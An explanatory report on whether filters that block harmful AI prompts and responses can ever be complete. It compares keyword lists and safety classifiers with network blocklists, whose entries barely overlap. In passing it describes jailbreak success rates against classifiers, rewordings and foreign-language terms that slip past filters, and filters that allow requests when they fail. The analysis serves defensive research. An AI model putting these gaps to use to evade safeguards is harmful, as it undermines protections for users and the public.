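# Can Denylists of Harmful AI Prompts and Outputs Ever Be Complete?

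## How denylists work and what it would mean for one to be complete

A denylist is a filter that blocks whatever it recognises as bad and allows everything else. Email providers use denylists against spam, and network administrators use them against malicious websites. Companies that offer AI models use them to keep people from getting help with things like weapons or computer break-ins. These filters check the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. Some are plain lists of words, while others are classifiers, which are models trained to score a text for harm.

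A new denylist misses things, so its operators keep adding to it. Network security gives some reason to doubt that these additions will ever produce a filter that misses nothing, because independently kept lists of malicious domains and addresses barely overlap. The implications for language filters are less clear, partly because "complete" can mean several things that are easily confused.

### From prompt to answer

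In a deployed AI system, text usually takes this path:

prompt → input filter → model → output filter → user

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, is a typical case. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that the classifiers flag returns an error. If the prompt passes, the model writes a response, which the classifiers also check. When an application waits for the whole response, a flagged one normally comes back empty. Other applications stream the response, showing each segment as soon as it is ready. The stream stops where the classifiers flag something, and the user keeps whatever had already arrived.

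The filter often checks more than what the user typed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so a document can trigger a block by itself. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged biology request is not refused outright but goes by default to a less capable model, Opus 5. The user sees a notice of this switch, called a fallback.

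Newer designs combine input and output filtering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reads the response together with its prompt while the model is still writing. A probe, which is a classifier that uses very little compute because it reuses the model's internal computations, scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute also reads the exchange, and the system blocks or allows it based on a weighted average of the two raw scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the second classifier). In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

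### How a word list and a classifier decide

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products never to store together because they could give off poisonous gas. Someone else asks which cleaning products to mix to make poisonous gas in a neighbour's flat. The two requests use nearly the same words, but only the second is harmful.

A keyword filter blocks text that contains listed words or patterns. Microsoft lets customers add their own lists of up to 10,000 terms to the filters on prompts or responses. Each entry is either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many spellings at once. The filter blocks both requests if "poisonous gas" is on the list and passes both if it isn't. An entry for "neighbour's flat" would separate the two, but it would also block many innocent questions and miss a request about poisoning a colleague. A request that says "toxic fumes"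 instead of "poisonous gas" would pass until someone added that phrase to the list.

To build a classifier filter, developers collect or generate texts, label them harmful or harmless, and train a model until its scores separate the two groups. Such a model might give the parent's question a score of 0.10 and the harmful request 0.85 (both numbers are invented), so an operator who blocks everything above 0.5 would stop only the second. Microsoft's classifiers instead rate text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for both prompts and responses.

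A classifier's scores can fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a freely downloadable classifier, points out that categories such as violence or cyber abuse each contain harmful and legitimate uses, so the classifier has to learn a boundary within each one. HaloGuard's developers write down that boundary before they generate any training data. They list the behaviour to block and the neighbouring uses to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security analysis.

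A denylist stops only the texts that match its entries, whereas a classifier can also score texts it was not trained on, often correctly. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which testers used jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's safeguards, to try to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers' work had been in the training data. With the best probe in place, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A list of earlier attack prompts would presumably have matched very few of them. The result probably overstates the probe's effectiveness, because the attacks were a fixed set and nobody had the chance to rework them against it.

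Filters that generalise can also miss harmful terms. In a post on Microsoft's community forum, *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a user reports that the service did not detect a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. A blocklist with a single pattern caught it at once.

### Why a classifier counts as a denylist

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes some older terms. It describes a *blacklist* as a list of discrete entities "previously determined to be associated with malicious activity". This report calls that a blocklist, meaning a denylist made of explicit entries, such as domain names or words. NIST describes a *whitelist* as the opposite, a list of things that an organisation has authorised in advance. The modern word is allowlist, which covers any filter that permits only what it recognises as acceptable.

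A classifier holds no entries, so it is not a blocklist, but it is still a denylist because text it doesn't flag goes through. It has no built-in default for unfamiliar text, since it scores every text it receives, and in principle it could score all strange text as dangerous. In practice, operators tune it to permit text by default. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A filter with that setting blocks only on fairly strong signs of harm, which an unfamiliar kind of harmful request will often lack. Microsoft's service also permits requests by default when its filtering system is down or too slow. The request still completes, unfiltered, with an error note attached.

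The same technology can also serve as an allowlist. A bank could train a classifier to recognise questions about accounts and loans, and have its chatbot decline everything else. Mistakes would then be easier to notice, because customers complain when a chatbot declines a reasonable question, whereas someone who gets a harmful answer past a denylist has no reason to report it.

The general argument against denylists is older than chatbots. Marcus Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, called the practice "enumerating badness". Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s, thought that listing attacks had made sense when there were about 15 well-known ways into a network. By 2005, a typical antivirus package tracked more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, which were easier to list. Ranum saw the constant need for updates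 as a sign that the approach was wrong, and recommended listing what is allowed and blocking everything else.

Allowlists work where there are few legitimate things to list. In *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, a later exchange with Ranum, Bruce Schneier (2011) observed that denylists suit places that admit almost everyone, such as casinos, which keep a book of banned players, while allowlists suit constrained settings, such as the computer in a hotel lobby. A general-purpose chatbot seems much closer to the casino, since nobody could write down all the legitimate things to ask it. Ranum's complaint applies fully to keyword filters but less directly to classifiers, because a classifier does not need a new entry for every new attack. How often it needs retraining is an empirical question.

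### Coverage, false positives and the threshold

Coverage, or recall, is the share of all harmful items that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. For a classifier, both depend on the threshold, which is the score above which it blocks an item. Suppose a classifier receives 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is general.

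| Block above a score of | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 1,000 | 95% | 10% |
| No threshold (block everything) | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 catches 35 more harmful requests but also blocks 990 more harmless ones. A better classifier can improve both rates at once, but moving the threshold of a given classifier improves one only by worsening the other. At 0.5, the false positive rate is only 1%, but 100 of the 180 blocked requests are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common. At a large provider's scale, that would mean blocking many harmless requests. As the bottom row shows, a filter can catch every harmful request by blocking everything, so a claim of completeness means little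 without the false positive rate.

Operators set the threshold according to how much harm a false alarm does. The probe in Anthropic's two-stage system can flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag there only triggers a closer look. Fallbacks also make false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from a decent model. Anthropic describes the blocks on Fable 5 and 5.1 as intentionally broad. They cover a large fraction of the biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and the company advises professional biologists against relying on these models for now. The probably harmless requests that an operator deliberately blocks are the filter's safety margin. This margin has limits, since people can still use Opus 5.5, which has similar biology classifiers, to interpret lab results or learn about biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your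 conversation with Opus 5*.

Real coverage is much harder to establish than the table suggests, because nobody has a full count of harmful requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few figures from a deployed system. After each response, a short added instruction has Claude assess the conversation for safety. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure coverage relative to the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both miss. Because the assessment comes after the response, it helps reviewers find misuse but cannot stop that response. Since June 2026 it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified,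 which is direct evidence that those methods had gaps.

The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this share is a rough ceiling on the false positive rate, but it does not measure coverage.

### Three meanings of convergence

People who expect denylists to become complete may expect any of three things:

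- Coverage approaches 100%, at a false positive rate that the operator can accept.
- Independent filters come to agree, so that their overlap (the share of entries or decisions they have in common) approaches 100%.
- The need for additions fades, whether these are new entries on a list or new training examples for a classifier.

A filter complete in the fullest sense would have full coverage and keep it without further additions. But each kind of convergence can occur without the others.

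Two filters can agree completely and still miss many harmful requests. If two companies train classifiers on the same public English examples, both might block the same 60 of the 100 harmful requests in the table and miss the other 40, perhaps because those are in Cantonese. The classifiers would agree perfectly but cover only 60% of the harmful requests. Filters can also disagree often while catching every harmful request. Two filters might each block all 100 harmful requests plus a different set of 100 harmless ones. Together they would block 300 requests but have only 100 in common, an overlap of one third.

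A denylist's need for additions is just as loosely related to its coverage. A maintainer who lists every new phishing site within minutes can keep coverage high for years, but must keep adding entries because criminals keep registering new domains. If a maintainer adds entries only when users report something, the list may stop growing once it includes the well-known attacks and the reports stop, even though unreported attacks still get through.

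If two filters with the same target are both nearly complete, they must catch mostly the same requests. For example, if each catches at least 90 of the same 100 harmful requests, each misses at most 10, so they must share at least 80 catches. If they share far fewer, at least one of them is well short of complete. High overlap does not show that either filter is complete, as the English-only classifiers illustrate. This reasoning does not apply to filters with different targets, since a list of phishing sites and a list of spam senders could each be complete for its own purpose with no entry in common.

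## How little independent blocklists of malicious indicators overlap

Network defenders keep blocklists of indicators, which are observable items they treat as signs of malice. The common kinds are domain names, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents). Volunteers publish some of these lists for free, and security companies sell others for hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Researchers have compared lists for more than a decade and usually find that most indicators appear on only one list.

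### Counting how many lists hold each indicator

*Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* (2015), by Leigh Metcalf and Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compared blocklists over the 30 months from January 2012 to June 2014. Earlier work on overlap had covered nine lists for seven days. The study began with 25 lists and had 85 by its second phase, which started in March 2013. Of those 85, 18 contained domain names and 67 contained IP addresses. The lists targeted many kinds of behaviour, including spam, phishing, malicious downloads and the control of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

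Metcalf and Spring counted how many lists each indicator appeared on at any time during the phase. In the second phase, 29,602,108 of the 30,784,571 different domains (96.16%) were on exactly one list, as were 100,532,890 of the 121,921,509 IP addresses (82.46%). A few indicators were on many more lists, including one address that appeared on 38.

These counts can overstate agreement, particularly for addresses. Internet providers reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an infected laptop in May could belong to another household's computer in June. If one list catches the laptop and another later catches the second computer, the two lists are counted as agreeing. Metcalf and Spring therefore treated the plain counts as an upper limit on overlap. To get a lower limit, they tested whether lists follow one another.

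The test covers pairs of lists that share more than 1,000 indicators. For every shared indicator, they took the number of days between its appearance on the first list and on the second. If neither list is consistently earlier, these gaps should average out to about zero. A t-test measures how far the average is from zero:

t = x̄ / (s / √n)

Here x̄ is the average gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of shared indicators. Reassigned addresses should not put one list consistently ahead of another, so they counted a pair's shared indicators as genuine overlap only when the average gap was clearly different from zero (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). Only 809,394 domains and 5,803,501 addresses qualified. The published ranges for the share of indicators unique to one list run from the plain count to this stricter one: 96.16% to 97.37% for domains, and 82.46% to 95.24% for addresses.

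The upper ends of these ranges are hard to trust because if two lists found the same domains equally fast, the test would count all their agreement as chance. Metcalf and Spring thought the test was probably too strict. The address figures also varied more than the range suggests. In the first phase, only 66% of the addresses from 2012 and 74% of those from early 2013 were on just one list. The domain figure stayed near 96% throughout.

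Lists with different entries could still cover the same criminals. If one IP address hosts 10,000 malicious domains, one list could contain half of them and a second list the other half, so the two would share no entries even though both covered the same server. To check for this, Metcalf and Spring expanded the first-phase lists, replacing each IP address with all the domains it hosted and each domain with its addresses. After they expanded the 2012 address lists, 77% of the resulting 212 million domains still traced back to only one of 11 lists. They found only one clear case of two lists that shared few entries before the expansion and nearly all of them (over 99%) afterwards. They didn't filter out innocent domains that happened to share a server with malicious ones, so the method is more likely to overstate the links between lists than to understate them.

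### The effect of one very large list

The share of indicators unique to one list can be misleading when the lists differ greatly in size. Suppose one list has 90 domains and another has 10, all of which are also on the first. Then 80 of the 90 different domains (89%) are on only one list, which suggests strong disagreement even though the larger list includes every domain on the smaller one.

Metcalf and Spring's domain lists are similarly uneven in size. One list, LD_2, has 24,103,937 domains, or 78% of the total, and the next largest has 2.8 million. The list sizes and counts they published are enough to calculate how much the other 17 lists overlap.

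| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on all 18 lists | Sum of the list sizes | 32,884,352 |
| Entries on the 17 lists other than LD_2 | 32,884,352 − 24,103,937 | 8,780,415 |
| Entries for domains on two or more lists | 32,884,352 − 29,602,108 | 3,282,244 |
| Most of these that LD_2 can account for | One for each shared domain | 1,182,463 |
| Fewest that the other 17 lists can account for | 3,282,244 − 1,182,463 | 2,099,781 |

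At least 2,099,781 of the 8,780,415 entries on the other 17 lists (24%) therefore also appear on another list. If LD_2 shared no domains with any other list, the 17 lists would account for all 3,282,244 shared entries, and the proportion would rise to 37%. Both figures are several times the 3.84% that the headline implies.

The correction is larger for IP addresses. The biggest list has 62.9 million of the 121.9 million addresses. By the same reasoning, between 50% and 68% of the entries on the other 66 lists also appear on at least one other list, although reassigned addresses inflate this range by an unknown amount.

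Even on the 17 smaller domain lists, most entries (63% to 76%) appear on no other list. LD_2, the largest list, can have contained at most 15% of the distinct domains on the other lists, so no list came close to making the rest redundant. But three lists supply about 80% of the entries on those 17, and some of the smallest lists could still consist mostly of duplicates. The 96% figure describes the pool of all known indicators and is little guide to a typical list.

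### Later comparisons

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, uses blocklists to measure abuse. In *RBL Evaluation Methodology*, Lloyd, Hernández-Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob (2023) compared ICANN's lists in pairs and found that most overlaps were below about 5%. Overlap again depended heavily on list size. SURBL, a large list, contained 85% of OpenPhish's domains, while OpenPhish contained only 1.5% of SURBL's. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the high overlaps to lists importing entries from open sources. Such agreement is weak confirmation, because both entries may come from a single observation.

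Lists could also differ because they target different things. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) removed much of this difference by grouping 47 feeds (regularly updated lists sent to subscribers) of IP addresses by the behaviour each claimed to track. They measured overlap within each group, using data they collected between December 2017 and July 2018. The last column below is the median across feeds, based on the share they report for each feed.

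| Behaviour of the listed addresses | Feeds | Addresses on one feed only | Share of the median feed's addresses on no other feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for open ports or weaknesses | 9 | 73% | 62% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | 9 | 88% | 63% |
| Controlling or distributing malware | 11 | over 97% | 61% |
| Belonging to a botnet | 8 | over 97% | 91% |
| Trying to exploit software flaws | 5 | over 97% | 98% |
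| Sending spam | 5 | over 97% | 91% |

Feed size again affected overlap in the malware group. The two largest feeds contained about 98% of the group's entries and shared almost none, whereas only 7% of the addresses in one small ransomware feed were unique to it. In the botnet, exploit and spam groups, at least 90% of the median feed's entries were unique to it. Data from a second period, two years apart from the first, gave consistent results.

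Li and colleagues also looked for copying between feeds. Of the addresses in Dangerrulez Brute, a password-guessing feed, 93% were also in the much larger Badips SSH. Badips SSH had listed 88% of the shared addresses first, so it can't have got most of them from the smaller feed.

Even expensive lists overlap very little when they track the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators from 2013 to 2018 for 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. On average, only 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes for each group came from both vendors. The highest overlap was 21%, for one group's IP addresses.

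Such low overlap limits how complete the two vendors' lists can be. Suppose every domain they list for a group really belongs to that group, and 4% of their combined domains are on both lists. The sizes of the two lists then add up to 104% of the combined set. The group's full set of domains is at least as large as the combined set, so at least one vendor lists no more than 52% of the group's domains. Overlap alone does not show how many domains both vendors miss.

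These numbers have limitations. The vendors use different names for the same groups, and Bouwman and colleagues matched the names using a public overview, but the vendors may have drawn a group's boundaries differently. The comparison also left out one vendor's bulk feed because the other had no equivalent. In late 2018, the second vendor listed a shared indicator more than a month after the first, on average, but that average is based on only 44 indicators.

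Free blocklists also seem to overlap little. *Blocklist Babel* (Feal, Vallina and colleagues, 2021) tracked 2,093 of them for six months, collected more than 13.5 million different records, and described the overlap as generally low. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists in June 2025, all of which claim to block threats. According to APNIC's account of the study, *DNS blocking in practice* (2026), the lists had 496,328, 195,933 and 180,521 domains, with only 665 on all three. About 93% of the domains were on only one list. However, 28% of the second list was also on the first, while less than 2% of the third was on either of the others.

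Plonka and colleagues then checked the lists against a week of traffic on a network that serves schools and universities, whose users had looked up 1.79 million different names. The three lists would have blocked 2,907, 236 and 27 of these, and no two lists had more than 27 in common.

Metcalf and Spring (2019), in *Domain generation and blacklists*, extended their own counts to December 2017 and still found 95% to 98% of indicators on only one list, after allowing for reassigned addresses. They also checked whether the low overlap could be explained by malware that generates long series of random-looking domain names to make blocking harder. If each list had picked up different names from the same series, we could learn little about the lists from the low overlap. In the second half of 2017, 97.7% of the domains on 11 lists appeared on only one. Accounting for generated names lowered this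 to 96.1% on average. *The Ecosystem of Detection and Blocklisting of Domain Generation* (2021), a journal article, also concludes that generated names reduce overlap but do not explain most of the disagreement. Both results use the share of all indicators, so a single dominant list could be inflating them too.

Coverage is harder to measure than overlap. In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) estimated coverage for particular malware families by comparing the domains each family used with 15 public blocklists and four run by antivirus companies. For most of the common families, all 15 public lists together had less than 20% of the malicious domains. The antivirus companies' lists were mostly much better, but still missed up to 26.5% of the domains for most families. On more than half of the public lists, 40% to 85% of the domains were unregistered by then, which made those entries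 useless.

### Why the lists differ

Metcalf and Spring explain the low overlap by three things that vary from list to list:

- the behaviour that the list-keeper tracks, such as phishing or spam
- the method of detecting it
- the place from which the list-keeper observes the internet, which they call the vantage

One company might find phishing sites by reading emails sent to decoy accounts in Germany, while a volunteer project collects reports of them from bank customers in Brazil. Their lists of phishing sites may have almost nothing in common.

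Blocklists that share a label sometimes track different behaviour. Plonka and colleagues found that list-keepers meant different things by "threat", and that one blocked a frequently visited domain that another took care never to block. Such differences cannot fully explain why lists overlap so little, because Li and colleagues found little overlap among most feeds that claim to track the same behaviour.

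Blocklists that use different detection methods often have different vantage points too. Hernandez Ganan (2025) explains in *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics* that volunteers rely on user reports and open feeds, so they miss attacks that their contributors don't notice. Security companies have their own data and analysis, but what they see depends on their customers' networks and partnerships. A list with good visibility in Eastern Europe would pick up a surge of malware there, while a list focused on North America might miss it entirely.

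*Domain Blocklist Ecosystem* (Spring, Metcalf and Weaver, 2015) studied data from Malcovery, a company that labelled indicators by how it had found them. Some came from the machines that sent spam, some from the text of the spam, and some from running the malware in the spam and recording which servers it contacted. These three groups barely overlapped. The main exception was that some malware contacted domains that also appeared in the text of spam messages. Since all the data came from the same vantage, this suggests that differences in vantage are not the main reason that lists differ.

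This suggests that lists would differ even if everyone observed the internet from the same place. But the test doesn't separate the effect of detection method from that of the addresses' behaviour, because sending spam and controlling malware are different activities and are also detected in different ways. It also covers only one company, and some of its groups were small, such as the list of 243 addresses that controlled malware.

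Lists probably also differ because their keepers are positioned to see different attacks. In Li and colleagues' data, scanning and password-guessing feeds overlapped more than most others. A machine that scans the whole internet will probably reach many list-keepers' sensors, while a phishing email aimed at one company may reach none. Chance could also contribute, since if each list-keeper saw only a small random sample of a very large pool of malicious domains, the lists would barely overlap even if everyone used the same method.

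Competition encourages list-keepers to specialise, because a customer who already has a good spam list has little reason to pay for a similar one. Metcalf and Spring compare list-keepers to species that spread out into separate niches. But competitors may also copy each other, which increases overlap.

Secrecy probably keeps the overlap low. List-keepers rarely reveal their detection methods, since criminals could use them to avoid being caught. Vendors also vet their customers, partly so that attackers can't look up which of their servers are on the list. These precautions make it harder for other list-keepers to copy the entries or learn from the methods, and for customers to find out what a list leaves out. Lloyd and colleagues note in *Block and Roll* (2023) that providers often give little information about their blind spots, for operational reasons.

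### Why there is no answer key

Scoring a blocklist properly requires a complete and correct record of what is malicious, which researchers call ground truth. Metcalf and Spring argue that no such record exists for the internet as a whole, and Li and colleagues knew of no reliable way to build one at any reasonable scale. Nobody observes all malicious activity, and anyone who compiles a reference list must choose what to look for, how to detect it and where to observe from, so the reference list is itself a blocklist with gaps. A fair comparison of two lists would hold two of these three choices fixed and vary the third, which Metcalf and Spring consider impossible in practice.

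Many indicators also have no single correct label, because whether an entry belongs on a blocklist can depend on what the list is for and when it is used. Both malware and ordinary software use Google's public DNS server at 8.8.8.8. A listed site may belong to an honest business that has since removed the malicious files.

Researchers can still find some obvious errors. Li and colleagues compiled addresses that almost certainly should not be blocked, such as those of popular websites, and addresses that were unreachable at the time. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address. At least some spam lists include such addresses on purpose, because known criminals control them. A feed that passes these checks could still be wrong about thousands of obscure addresses. Kührer and colleagues had a better reference for the malware families they studied, but it does not help with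 malware that nobody has analysed.

Without a known correct list to check against, the choice of blocklists can determine the result. Metcalf and Spring warn that researchers who test a new detector against existing blocklists could pick the list that makes it look best. Hernandez Ganan ranked top-level domains (endings such as .com) by the amount of reported abuse. One top-level domain ranked eighth when all of ICANN's sources were used but 51st when only the open ones were. The top two were the same either way, so the most abused top-level domains may be fairly easy to identify.

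The same problem affects a 2026 dispute over counts of abusive domains. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Rose and Aaron (2026) presented a study by the consultancy Interisle. Security providers had already blocklisted 10% of all domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, and Interisle estimated that criminals had registered about 20%. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals and What It Does Not* objected to comparing these counts with those of a platform that uses ICANN's narrower definition of abuse. It argued that the numbers differ because they measure different things, not because one side fails to detect abuse. Aaron replied in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that each list has limited visibility and that adding good lists reveals more of the abuse. Both explanations are plausible and can both be true, but without ground truth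 we can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

### Where else the pattern might hold

Metcalf and Spring suggest that blocklists will behave this way wherever two conditions hold:

- Defenders respond to threats mainly by blocking items that someone has already identified.
- Attackers can produce one more item at almost no cost.

The second condition matters because when new domains are cheap, a criminal can use separate ones for different purposes and victims, and abandon each one after someone lists it. Each list-keeper then sees different domains. If domains were expensive, criminals would have to reuse them, and more list-keepers would come across the same ones.

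IP addresses are scarcer than domains, so attackers should reuse them more, and Metcalf and Spring's address lists did overlap more than their domain lists, though reassigned addresses explain part of this. Metcalf and Spring also predicted low overlap among antivirus signatures, which are essentially blocklists of files. Bouwman and colleagues later found a 2.5% overlap in file hashes, which is consistent with this prediction, but low overlap is easy to predict for hashes because almost any change to a file gives it a new one. Domains still seem cheap enough for attackers to keep replacing them, as Aaron describes criminals who use up large numbers of domains and then buy more.

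Metcalf and Spring proposed this as a hypothesis for future work and did not test it or apply it to language. Rewording a request is even easier than registering a domain, so keyword filters appear to meet both conditions. Classifier filters clearly also face new items that are easy to produce, but they fit the first condition less well because they can block some requests that nobody has identified before.

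## How much a list misses: unseen items and turnover

If independently kept lists barely overlap, many malicious domains are probably on no list. Biologists use the overlap between samples to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and researchers have tried this method on phishing sites. But it depends on assumptions that blocklists rarely meet, so low overlap is weaker evidence about completeness than it seems.

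### Estimating the total from the overlap

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch some, mark them and let them go. If 5% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 5% of all the fish.

Two blocklists can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one list has 10,000 domains, the other has 8,000, and 400 are on both. The shared domains make up 5% of the second list. If the second list is a fair sample of all malicious domains, the first list contains about 5% of them, and 10,000 is 5% of 200,000. With n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the lists, m for the number of shared entries and N for the total:

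m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which belongs to a family of methods called capture-recapture. Together, the two lists have 17,600 different domains (10,000 + 8,000 − 400), or 8.8% of the estimated total. If they shared 4,000 domains instead of 400, the estimated total would be 20,000, and together they would cover 70% of it.

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture methods to estimate the number of patients when every register is incomplete, as Chao, Tsay and colleagues describe in *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data*. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the idea to two major reports of phishing sites, and warned that a meaningful estimate must account for complications in how phishers operate. Metcalf and Spring thought their lists were probably incomplete even when combined, because so few overlapped,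 but they wanted more work on capture-recapture to be sure.

### How the assumptions fail

The estimate assumes that the two lists find domains independently, that every domain is equally likely to be found, and that the set of malicious domains stays the same.

Copying violates the first assumption. Suppose there are 200,000 malicious domains, and the keeper of the 8,000-entry list copies 2,000 domains it lacks from the other list. Both lists now have 10,000 entries and share 2,400, so the estimate falls to about 42,000. The lists then appear to cover a much larger share of malicious domains than they do, although the copying added nothing to their combined contents.

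Specialisation has the opposite effect. In a hypothetical set of 20,000 phishing domains and 20,000 malware domains, one list catches 45% of the phishing domains and 5% of the malware domains, and the other does the reverse. Each list has 10,000 entries, and they share about 900. The formula gives a total of about 111,000, nearly three times the true 40,000. Together the lists cover 48% of the malicious domains, but their coverage would be only 17% if the estimate were correct.

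The estimate can also be too low when some domains are harder to find than others. Suppose each list independently catches half of the same 20,000 conspicuous domains, and neither catches any of another 180,000 that criminals hide well. Each list then has about 10,000 entries, and about 5,000 appear on both. The formula gives a total of 20,000, when there are actually 200,000 domains.

A single formula covers both kinds of error. Let p be a domain's chance of appearing on the first list and q its chance of appearing on the second, with averages p̄ and q̄ over all domains. If the list-keepers don't copy, the estimate comes out at roughly:

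N × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + c)

Here c is the covariance of p and q, which is positive when the domains more likely to appear on one list are also more likely to appear on the other. A positive c makes the estimate too low, and a negative c makes it too high. The covariance is zero if every domain is equally likely to be listed, but it can also be zero when the chances vary, as long as the domains more likely to appear on one list have only an average chance of appearing on the other.

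Researchers can't estimate c from only the sizes of two lists and their overlap. Wesson et al. (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, note that independence is hard to achieve in practice and that correcting for dependence takes at least three lists. Two lists give three counts (domains on the first list only, on the second only, and on both), which is just enough to estimate the total and each list's catch rate. Three lists give seven counts, so a model can also include terms for the dependence between each pair of lists. Even then, researchers must assume something about the domains on no list.

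The set of malicious domains also changes while list-keepers observe it. Suppose 100,000 are active in January and criminals replace half of them by June. One list catches 10,000 in January and another catches 10,000 in June. About 5,000 of the domains on the January list are still active in June, and the June list catches about 500 of those. The formula then gives 200,000, which is twice the number active at any one time and more than the 150,000 active in at least one of the two months.

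Wrong entries can also inflate the estimate. If half the entries on each of the original lists of 10,000 and 8,000 are harmless domains, and no harmless domain appears on both lists, the correct estimate is 5,000 × 4,000 / 400 = 50,000 rather than 200,000.

### Two lists can share nothing and still be complete together

Low overlap between lists doesn't by itself prove that the lists together are missing anything. Suppose one list-keeper finds every phishing domain that ends in .com, and another finds every phishing domain that doesn't. Their lists have no entries in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero and the estimated total is infinite, even though the two lists together are complete.

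Low overlap does limit how much each list can cover, as it did for the two expensive vendors' lists. Metcalf and Spring's 18 domain lists had 32.9 million entries for 30.8 million different domains, so the average list had 5.9% of the domains found across all 18. If all those domains were malicious, the average list covered at most 5.9% of malicious domains, however many more were missing from every list. This bound doesn't assume that the lists are independent. But low overlap helps a defender who can use every list, because lists of a given size cover more together when they share fewer entries.

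Finding gaps in the combined lists requires evidence from outside them. Kührer and colleagues gathered such evidence for 13 malware families by running more than 300,000 malware samples and recording which domains the programs contacted. The 15 public lists they studied specialised somewhat, like the two phishing lists above. Together the lists contained 89% of the domains for Citadel, a family for which Microsoft had published a dedicated list, and between 53% and 59% for three others that had their own trackers. Even combined, the lists covered the other nine families much less well. They had only 1.2% of the 417 domains used by Sality, which researchers had known about since 2003.

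The antivirus companies' lists came closer to filling each other's gaps. Bitdefender listed 27% of the domains for the SpyEye family and McAfee listed 61%, while the four companies together listed 83%. Researchers could not have worked out the size of these gains, or the gaps in the public lists, from the overlap between lists alone.

### The 18 domain lists

With more than two lists, a common choice is the Chao2 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the number of items on exactly one list (Q₁), the number on exactly two (Q₂) and the number of lists (T):

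unseen items = (T − 1)/T × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

If most items turn up once and very few turn up twice, then items are generally hard to catch, and many must have escaped altogether. To see where the formula comes from, suppose every item has the same chance p of appearing on each list. The expected share of items on a given number of lists is then:

| Number of lists | Expected share of items |
|---|---|
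| None | (1 − p)ᵀ |
| Exactly one | T × p × (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ |
| Exactly two | T(T − 1)/2 × p² × (1 − p)ᵀ⁻² |

Squaring the second share and dividing by the third cancels p² and leaves the first share multiplied by 2T/(T − 1). Rearranging gives the estimator. Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that the formula gives a lower bound when some items are harder to catch than others, because the harder items are more common among the unseen than among those seen once or twice. But this result requires that the samples are independent and that each item's chance of appearing stays the same from sample to sample.

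For Metcalf and Spring's 18 lists, Q₁ is 29,602,108 and Q₂ is 780,162, so the estimate is:

17/18 × 29,602,108² / (2 × 780,162) ≈ 530 million unseen domains

Adding the 30.8 million listed domains gives a supposed lower bound of 561 million malicious domains. This is twice the number of domains registered worldwide on 30 June 2014, the last day of the study, which Verisign's *Internet Grows to 280 Million Domain Names in the Second Quarter* (2014) puts at 280 million.

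The comparison isn't exact, since 280 million is a count for one day and the lists cover 15 months, during which some domains lapsed and others replaced them. But for 561 million different malicious domains to have existed during the study, about 281 million domains would have had to lapse in those 15 months, and every domain in the world, including those of banks and newspapers, would have had to be malicious.

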